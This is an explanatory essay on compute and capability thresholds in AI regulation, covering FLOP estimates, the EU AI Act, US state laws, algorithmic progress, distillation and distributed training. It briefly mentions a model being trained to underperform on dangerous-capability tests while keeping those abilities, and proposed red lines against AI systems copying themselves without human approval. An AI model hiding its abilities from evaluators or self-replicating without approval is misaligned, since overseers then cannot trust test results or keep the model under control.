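# Fixed Compute and Capability Thresholds as AI Safeguards, and Their Limits

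## What a threshold measures and what crossing it means

In AI governance, a threshold is a rule that triggers a consequence when a measured quantity exceeds a fixed value. Governments and AI companies use thresholds to single out the few AI models that they think could do serious damage, for instance by helping someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. The quantity is usually either the amount of computation used to train the model or the ability it shows in tests. Whether harm follows also depends on who uses the model afterwards, what they do with it, with what tools, for how long and behind what safeguards. The question is therefore whether one number, fixed in advance, can keep every use of a model within acceptable risk.

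### From training to deployment

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights make up nearly all of the model's parameters, the numbers it learns from data during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, which changes the model's behaviour or abilities. For example, a hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images.

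Inference means running the finished model. A user sends a request, and the model computes an answer without changing its weights. The computation this uses is called inference compute. For most of the past decade, developers made models more capable mainly by enlarging the training run. But Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from work done after pre-training and from extra inference compute, which lets a model go through many intermediate steps before it answers.

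A deployment is a particular way of running a model, including its users, tools, running time, number of copies and safeguards. Use inside the developer's company counts as deployment too. One model can have many deployments. For example, the same weights might answer schoolchildren's questions behind a content filter and, in another deployment, write software for days with internet access. If the developer publishes the weights, the model has "open weights", and anyone can download it, alter it and choose how to deploy it.

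### Risk, capability and compute

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold by what they measure. A risk threshold is the most direct because it limits expected harm, in terms of likelihood and severity. Aviation has used such limits for decades. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI equivalent might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the yearly probability of a cyberattack above a certain size.

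A numerical risk limit means little unless its scope is defined. American regulators of rocket launches once applied a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The number more than tripled, but the total permitted risk stayed about the same. Regulators also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and the country.

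The difficulty with risk thresholds for AI is that nobody can yet estimate the risk well. There are few past incidents to count, the worst outcomes are rare by nature, and the relevant knowledge lies in different hands: companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might want to misuse them. For this reason Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, judged by tests. Ideally a company would derive the capability threshold from a risk threshold:

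1. It decides how much risk of a given kind is acceptable.
2. It draws up a risk model, a map of the paths from ability to harm. On one path a terrorist group conceives of a biological weapon, develops it and uses it.
3. It looks for the level of ability at which, on that map, the estimated risk would pass the acceptable level unless someone added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold.

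Testers then have to find out whether a model has reached the level. Their result depends partly on elicitation, the effort they make to bring out the model's full ability. A model that fails a task when simply asked may succeed with better instructions, suitable tools or more attempts.

A compute threshold is a less direct measure than a capability threshold. It relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computation. It is convenient because it can apply early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, points out that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, whereas test results require a finished model and effects on society appear only after deployment. A duty to secure the model during training, for example,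 has to depend on something known by then.

Thresholds based on capability are more convenient than those based on risk, and thresholds based on compute are more convenient still, but each step loses information. Capability leaves out how many malicious people have access to the model, how skilled and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. Compute leaves out all of that, plus whatever makes one training run more productive than another. Suppose, with invented figures, that compute correlates with capability at 0.8 and capability with risk at 0.7, and that compute affects risk only through capability. If the relations are linear, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so compute accounts for only about 31% of the variation in risk (0.56 squared). Koessler and colleagues accordingly use compute only as an initial filter. They would not decide whether a company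 may go ahead based on compute alone or, for now, on risk estimates alone.

### Counting the computation

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication or one addition. (The similar abbreviation FLOPS often means operations per second, which is the speed of a chip and a different matter.) Developers of language models estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

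training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 is roughly the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token, a piece of text that is typically a word or part of one. Processing the token takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more.

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released with open weights in 2024, makes a convenient example. It has 405 billion parameters, and a set of technical notes on the model, *Llama 3.1*, gives its training data as 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is then

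6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which agrees with the training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta's own team gives in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The rule works for older models too. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, comes out at 3.15 × 10^23, against 3.14 × 10^23 in the table of models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Llama's total puts it above the line of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and below the line of 10^26 in a US executive order that the government has since rescinded.

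The rule needs care with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows the usual practice of counting only those active parameters. Under this method, a very large model can still have a moderate compute total.

Small models can also have large compute totals. In the same paper's estimates, Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, comes to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five times the figure for GPT-3, which has over twenty times as many parameters. Two very different models can also have almost the same total. Gopher (280 billion parameters, 325 billion tokens) and Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.34 trillion tokens) are both near 5.5 × 10^23 in the 2022 table. The total measures how much arithmetic was used in training, but not how the developer divided it between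 the size of the model and the amount of text.

The training total also excludes anything that happens after training. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so Llama 3.1 405B uses roughly 8 × 10^11 FLOP for each token at inference. Its users would have to run about 47 trillion tokens through it to equal the compute of the training run. However much they use it, its position relative to a training-compute threshold stays the same.

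### Triggers, safe limits and bans

The same number may mean very different things in two rules. Bommasani and colleagues treat a threshold as a trigger. They define it as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and subjects whatever surpasses that value to more regulatory scrutiny. In one of their examples, an American bank with $250 billion or more in assets comes under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. A bank with $240 billion falls below that threshold, but this doesn't mean it is well run.

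A safe limit is a line below which people treat an activity as acceptable without further checks. American law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, and a toy that tests below this figure meets the lead requirement for sale. A ban prohibits an activity, either outright or above a cap. The United States bans any smoking on passenger flights. The lead rule is also a ban, because it prohibits the sale of children's products that exceed the cap.

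Some industries combine a cap with a safe limit. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

Compute thresholds in AI law are triggers because crossing them brings duties such as testing and reporting. Capability thresholds are harder to classify. AI companies' safety policies use them as triggers for stronger safeguards, but Koessler and colleagues observe that they also define when a risky activity may go ahead, namely when the model falls below the threshold or has adequate safeguards. For a model below the threshold, it therefore serves as a safe limit, at least with respect to those extra safeguards. There are also proposals for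 "red lines", which would ban certain abilities in all AI systems, whatever the safeguards, such as copying themselves without human approval.

A trigger can become a safe limit in practice without anyone deciding that it should. If a law requires checks only for models above the threshold, and no authority has the means or the duty to examine the rest, models below it go into use unexamined, as if someone had declared them safe.

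A threshold used to trigger scrutiny is worth having if the models above it deserve scrutiny more often than those below. A threshold used as a safe limit has to hold for every model below it in every deployment, including the most dangerous one anyone will think of, so a single bad case refutes it.

### Missed models and false alarms

Any threshold can miss a dangerous model that falls below it or catch a harmless one that lies above it. Bommasani and colleagues attribute these errors to setting a single cutoff when most risks vary continuously, and to the habit of measuring what is easy to measure. Their clearest example of both errors is a threshold based on a developer's number of employees. It could miss DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with highly influential models, and catch an old industrial firm with a huge workforce that is only trying AI out.

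Raising or lowering a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) quotes a respondent to a public consultation who said that if a compute threshold is too low, too many models face scrutiny and reporting every year, and if it is too high, it becomes "a decorative measure". Only a quantity that tracks the danger more closely can reduce both errors at once.

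A threshold can be useful as a trigger for inspection even if it makes errors that would be unacceptable in a safe limit. Suppose that 10 of 200 models would be dangerous in at least one likely deployment, and that a compute threshold catches 20 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. This is a very good trigger, because inspectors find four-fifths of the dangerous models by examining a tenth of the total, and the 12 false alarms lead only to some paperwork and some weeks of testing. But if the threshold is used as a safe limit, 180 models go unchecked, and 2 of them are dangerous. If either could help cause a mass-casualty attack, the limit is inadequate even though the other 178 are harmless.

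Expert opinion leans the same way. In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that compute thresholds should not by themselves determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk scored 1.20 on average. The statement that they should help identify systems for further scrutiny scored 0.68, and respondents from the private sector leaned slightly against it (−0.17, compared with 0.79 for everyone else). The survey is not fully independent support for Koessler and colleagues, because Schuett worked on both papers and the survey took its definition of a threshold from the earlier one.

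The harm done by each of the two errors also affects where the threshold should go. With a trigger, a false alarm leads to an inspection that finds nothing, so a regulator with enough inspectors can set the threshold low. With a ban, a false alarm deprives people of a useful and harmless product, which is a reason to set it high. A safe limit has to lie below every dangerous model. If, in the example, the dangerous model with the least training compute ranked 150th out of 200, at least 150 models would need checking to find the 10 dangerous ones.

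## How laws use training compute to select models

Legislators in the European Union and the United States use training compute to select the models they think need the most attention. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, and Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, make the fullest case for this. Both teams recommend compute as a trigger but admit that it measures risk only roughly.

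### The case for compute

The basic argument for selecting models by training compute rests on scaling laws, which show that a model's loss, the amount of error in its predictions, falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers use more compute. Practical abilities also improve, but less evenly. Pistillo and colleagues cite early versions of GPT-3, which scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, in which a nearly correct answer earns nothing. The explanation makes little difference to a regulator, because a cyberattack may do a lot of damage if it works but does none if it only nearly works. Unforeseen abilities are therefore most likely to appear in the largest training runs.

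Compute is also easy to count. It is a single number that means the same on any hardware, whereas a test score depends on the choice of questions and on whether the answers were in the training data. A developer could train a model to do badly on a known test of dangerous abilities without removing those abilities, but cutting the compute usually makes the model worse. However, there is no industry standard for counting compute, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that companies might find "creative ways" to do the accounting.

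A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because a large run takes tens of thousands of chips that the company must budget for. Outsiders can check the amount without seeing the model or its data, since cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100, an Nvidia chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A run of 10^25 FLOP would then need about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A customer could hardly hide a job of that size from the company that owns the chips, though it might split the job between several providers.

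Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. They assume a low chip rental price and leave out the cost of staff and earlier experiments. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on one model.

### Which reasons support a trigger and which a safe limit

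Most of these advantages make a threshold easy to administer. Regulators can count compute, learn it early and check it from outside, which is useful for any rule but doesn't show whether a model below the threshold is harmless. The cost argument supports using the threshold only as a trigger. It is a good reason to spare a small company paperwork, but a model that is cheap to train can still be dangerous.

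The difficulty of evading the threshold comes closer to justifying it as a safe limit. If developers could never cut compute without losing a dangerous ability, every model below the threshold would lack that ability. But Heim and Koessler claim this only for a given architecture and training algorithm, and another developer with a better algorithm may get the same ability from less compute.

A safe limit would therefore have to rest on the correlation between compute and risk. Heim and Koessler link the two through loss and capability, and none of the correlations involved is perfect. An imperfect correlation can be good enough for a trigger, but not for a safe limit, which must hold without exception. Both teams mention exceptions, such as specialised biological models that need very little compute.

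Heim and Koessler conclude from this that, in general, the cruder a measure is, the lighter and easier to reverse the duties it triggers should be. Crossing a compute threshold may oblige a company to notify the government, test the model, and take a few precautions that it can drop if the tests find nothing. Decisions about permanent safeguards should wait for the test results. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create.

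In one passage, Heim and Koessler go further and write that the filter removes models "highly unlikely to pose risks of large-scale societal harm". A safe limit would need a stronger version of this claim. Their claim may have been true of most small models in 2024, but it is empirical, so regulators would have to keep testing it on the models that the filter excludes from scrutiny.

### The European Union's presumption

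The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The basic duties are to provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy, and they apply to models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are those with "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

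The legal test is capability, and training compute serves as evidence of it. If a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the authorities presume that the model has high-impact capabilities unless its provider, the company responsible for it, shows otherwise.

According to the Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble), cumulative training compute includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so work beyond pre-training can push a model over the threshold. Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens. Pre-training takes 6 × (200 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. If later training adds 5%, the total is 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP and the presumption applies.

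Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws are based on it, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute, and that downstream developers fine-tune the same model so often that nobody could keep the total up to date. The second argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because developers get more of their gains from work after pre-training.

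A provider that crosses the line, or learns that it will, must notify the European Commission without delay and within two weeks at most. The Commission explained the procedure in guidelines in July 2025. As the law firm Orrick points out in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the notice may fall due before training is complete. The reasoning is that a company has to allocate its chips in advance, so it can work out the total in advance too. (The guidelines also contain a separate compute test for companies that modify someone else's model.)

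The provider can then try to rebut the presumption. To do so, it has to show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). The burden of proof is on the provider, which has the model and the test results. If it succeeds, Heim and Koessler expect that it may stop the extra evaluations and drop the precautionary security measures. A provider that trained a huge but mediocre model therefore has a way to avoid these requirements.

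The Commission can also classify a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing a systemic risk. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality and amount of training data, and the number of users. The German outlet Digital Magazin warns that developers cannot assume that a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP will escape this classification.

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that leaves the main text of the law unchanged. Heim and Koessler think the threshold should change, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which keep improving. It has not changed so far. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a legal commentary on a state law of July 2026, still gives the European threshold as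 10^25. The Commission's AI Office has published answers to common questions about the rules, which Digital Magazin reads as confirming that the threshold is a presumption and not a final definition.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Act describes these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, describes two of the Code's provisions. Companies that sign the Code agree to use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find qualified experts. They also accept deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for harm to someone's health,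 rights or property.

Training compute seems too rough a filter to justify the duty to reduce risks. Heim and Koessler argue that the Code should instead make the required measures depend on evaluation results. A company whose model crossed the compute threshold but scored low on tests of dangerous capabilities would then have few measures to take.

### The American line at 10^26

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to tell the government about current and planned training runs above these thresholds, report how they protected the model weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The order did not directly require companies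 to red-team their models, but a company with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible.

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the most advanced models had been trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The European threshold therefore covered several models already in use, while the general American threshold was meant for the next generation, and no company had officially reported a model above it. President Trump revoked the American order when he took office in January 2025.

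California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the cost test would have been the stricter one, exempting models trained with up to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

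A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. In its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". In *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), the law firm Mayer Brown lists the main duties: developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. The heaviest duties, including the framework, apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025).

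An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a computing cost of $100 million. It also had a separate rule for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. CSIS links that rule to concern about DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025, and suggests that legislators probably dropped it because other techniques might also produce small, powerful models. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). The final text has the same compute and revenue tests as California's.

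Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. As Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had over $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a "large frontier developer" and must hire independent auditors every year, which no other state requires. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, as Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The maximum penalties are modest, at $1 million for a first violation (at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue) and $3 million for later ones, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

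| Rule | Training compute | Extra conditions | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | Provider may rebut; Commission may designate models below the line | Notify, evaluate, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force since August 2024 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 operations; over 10^23 for mainly biological data | No cost or revenue test | Report training plans, security of weights and red-teaming results | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
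| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Safety framework, report before release, risk assessments, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours, annual outside audits | Signed July 2026; first duties in 2027, most in 2028 |

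The revenue test protects small businesses, but it makes a developer's duties depend partly on revenue, which gives a regulator no information about the model. A young, well-funded company with few customers could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations and still have revenue far below $500 million. It would then have lighter duties than an established rival with an equally capable model.

The state laws also use compute only for the first selection of models. Illinois sets the compute threshold, but it requires large frontier developers to define their own thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to describe how they test models against those thresholds.

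According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26, so the European threshold of 10^25 covered roughly six times as many models. Mondaq cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Such lists depend on outside estimates because many developers don't disclose their compute figures. Epoch's list of three models includes none from Anthropic, even though the reported ability of Anthropic's Mythos to find thousands of software vulnerabilities led the White House to consider government review of new models before release. Mythos may have been above the threshold despite being absent from the list. Outside verification is one of the main arguments for using compute, but it works only if developers or cloud companies are required to hand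 over their records.

The federal government has not replaced Biden's compute threshold. In June 2026 President Trump issued an order that set up a voluntary scheme and, according to Mondaq, lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. The same month, two members of Congress published a draft bill with the familiar thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The bill would also override, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

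### Below the line and after training

Under all of these rules, a model below the compute threshold is exempt from certain duties, but no authority has tested it or certified it as safe. The European Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk. US states have less room to act. An early draft of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers might create a substantial catastrophic risk, but the final law omits this requirement.

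Newsom's objection to SB 1047 therefore also applies to the scope of SB 53. The stronger defence of SB 53 is that it demands less, since a crude measure is easier to justify when exceeding the threshold mainly means having to publish documents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But transparency about the largest models gives the public no information about smaller ones.

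Developers whose models fall below the compute threshold remain subject to ordinary law. If a small model causes harm, the victim can sue, and prosecutors can charge anyone who used it to commit a crime. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts might treat high training compute as one sign that a developer should have foreseen the harm. It would be risky for courts to accept low compute as proof that nobody could have foreseen it, because that would turn a threshold for triggering legal duties into a limit below which models are presumed safe.

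None of these laws attaches duties to the amount of inference compute. The European count of training compute stops at deployment. It includes the compute used to run a model that generates synthetic training data, but only because that data is used to train another model. Biden's order came closest with a separate reporting rule for large computing clusters, which can run models as well as train them. That rule depended on how many operations the cluster could perform per second, regardless of how its owner used it.

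Pistillo and colleagues recognise that inference compute matters. With more of it, a user can run many copies of a model in parallel, or give a model the same problem many times and keep the best answer. They see three practical obstacles to counting it: developers rarely publish the data, techniques for running models efficiently vary, and researchers know less about how inference compute affects capability than about how training compute does. They leave open whether an inference threshold could work alongside the training threshold.

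Some duties cover how companies use their models. In Illinois, for example, a large frontier developer must manage catastrophic risks from using its models inside the company. But whether a model qualifies still depends on its training compute. A company whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train has no such duty under the Illinois law, however heavily it uses the model.

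## Why a fixed compute number loses its meaning over time

A developer in 2026 can build a far more capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations than a developer could in 2023. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds at a fixed number of operations, so the capability that number corresponds to rises every year. Chips also get cheaper and budgets grow, so more companies reach the threshold. A threshold meant for the most dangerous models of one year can therefore miss dangerous models a few years later and also cover ordinary ones.

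### How fast the required compute falls

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in method that lets developers build an equally capable model with less computation. It may come from a better network design, cleaner training data or better use of the available compute. DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla with almost the same amount of compute, but gave Chinchilla fewer parameters and more text. Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions correctly on a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher.

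Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year. If the ability takes C operations today, it will take C / g^t operations in t years. An ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need only 10^25 when g^t = 10, and taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

t = ln 10 / ln g

At g = 3, this is 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years. A hundredfold gap takes twice as long as a tenfold gap, because ln 100 is twice ln 10.

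The hard part is estimating g. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analyzed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of text prediction. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every 8 months, which makes g nearly 3. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold fall in the compute needed could take anywhere from 1.4 to 3.9 years.

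Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and other researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind put many tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimate g at about 6. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, got much higher estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of several scores on a general index of ability, he measured how fast the least compute used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. A weighted average of the rates was 60, and the median was 16.

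| Estimate | g per year | From 10^26 to 10^25 | From 10^27 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Scher, median | 16 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

Scher described his analysis as quick and possibly wrong. He forecast that the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall by a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A tenfold fall would take more than three years at the low end of that range and about five months at the high end.

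The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers gains from pre-training, measured by the error in predicting text. Scher's figures also include gains from later training, and he follows only the most efficient model at each level. He calls this "catch-up" progress, meaning how little compute later developers need to reach an ability that someone else already has. This is the relevant rate for a safe limit, because the limit fails as soon as one developer reaches a dangerous ability with less compute than the limit. But the method may exaggerate the rate. A small model can do well on an index because its training data resembled the questions, and still be much worse than an older, larger model at a long practical task such as breaking into a company's network.

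Evidence also suggests that g depends on model size. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small models with and without the main inventions of 2012 to 2023. The inventions they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, whereas the 2024 study implied a gain of about 22,000-fold over the same period. Much of the difference came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so progress for small models may have been much slower than the headline rates, and the formula is not a reliable way to predict what a laptop-sized model will be able to do in ten years. A constant g is a more plausible assumption over one factor of ten near the top of the range.

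President Biden's order set its threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. Even at g = 3, the lowest of these central estimates, a training run of that size three years later would match a run of about 2.7 × 10^27 operations using 2023 methods, which is 27 times as much compute. To keep marking the same level of ability, the threshold would have had to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 by October 2026, or to 4.6 × 10^23 at g = 6. Both figures are below the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The three states nevertheless adopted Biden's number unchanged in 2025 and 2026.

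Whether the number should have fallen depends on its purpose. If legislators want to identify models that can do a certain kind of damage, the number has to fall as methods improve. If they want to identify the few most advanced models, it has to rise, because the leading companies keep enlarging their training runs. A fixed number can serve both purposes only for a short time after it is set.

### Learning from a stronger model

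Distillation is a quicker way to get a strong model with little compute. The developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Ordinary text shows the student only which word came next. A teacher can supply the probability it assigns to every possible next word, so the student also learns which alternatives were nearly right. A developer who can't see those probabilities can still fine-tune the student on thousands of solved problems that the teacher generates.

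The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025 and published the results in *DeepSeek-R1*. It fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its R1 model. After distillation, one of these students, Qwen2.5-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition for American school students. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on Qwen2.5-32B, letting it practise on problems and rewarding correct answers, and that version solved 47%.

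The extra compute was tiny. Qwen2.5-32B has 32.5 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens (an assumed figure) and the student went through them twice, fine-tuning took

6 × (32.5 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP,

less than a twentieth of 1% of the pre-training. The teacher was not large by this measure either. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold.

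In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, but the compute used to train the teacher counts only toward the teacher's total. The European rules close a small part of this gap by including the compute used to generate synthetic data. For example, a teacher with 400 billion parameters might take 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens with it would take 2 × (400 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on those tokens and 4 trillion others would take another 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The student's total under the European rules would be 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to train the teacher. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but its definition does not mention teacher models.

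A student model still needs a teacher, which somebody has to train first. If the teacher is above the threshold, regulators learn about a new ability when it first appears and have some warning before smaller models copy it. This is a fair defence of compute as a trigger, but it depends on regulators using the warning to examine models below the threshold, which the American state laws don't require anyone to do. The warning may also be short, judging by Scher's high estimate, which is based on data that include any gains small models made by learning from larger ones.

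### Training in many places at once

In an ordinary large training run, tens of thousands of chips exchange results after every step. This requires very fast connections, so the chips usually sit in one building or several neighbouring ones, which makes the run easy for a cloud company to notice.

Distributed training loosens that requirement. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one method in *DiLoCo* (2023). Each group of chips separately trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps. The groups then share the changes to their copies, combine them into one update, and start again from the updated model. In the team's tests, eight groups training this way did as well as a fully connected system while communicating 500 times less.

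Every operation still counts towards the total, so a developer who trains in ten places has the same legal duties as one who trains in one, but those duties are harder to enforce. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. At 40% of that speed, it completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a run of 10^26 operations in that time needs about 32,000 chips. If the developer spreads them evenly over ten cloud companies in different countries, each company sees a customer with 3,200 chips, which looks like a run of 10^25 operations. None of the companies could tell that the customer had crossed the American threshold unless they compared records.

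So far this is mostly a concern for the future. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained across three continents in 2024, used a trillion tokens of training data. Its training took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the American threshold. Hiding a run of 10^26 FLOP would also mean renting or buying chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars without drawing attention. But hiding a run gets easier as the required compute falls. If an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today takes 10^25 in two years, the developer will have a tenth as many chips to hide.

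### Hooker's critique and what followed

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made many of these points in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that compute thresholds as governments had set them would probably fail to reduce risk.

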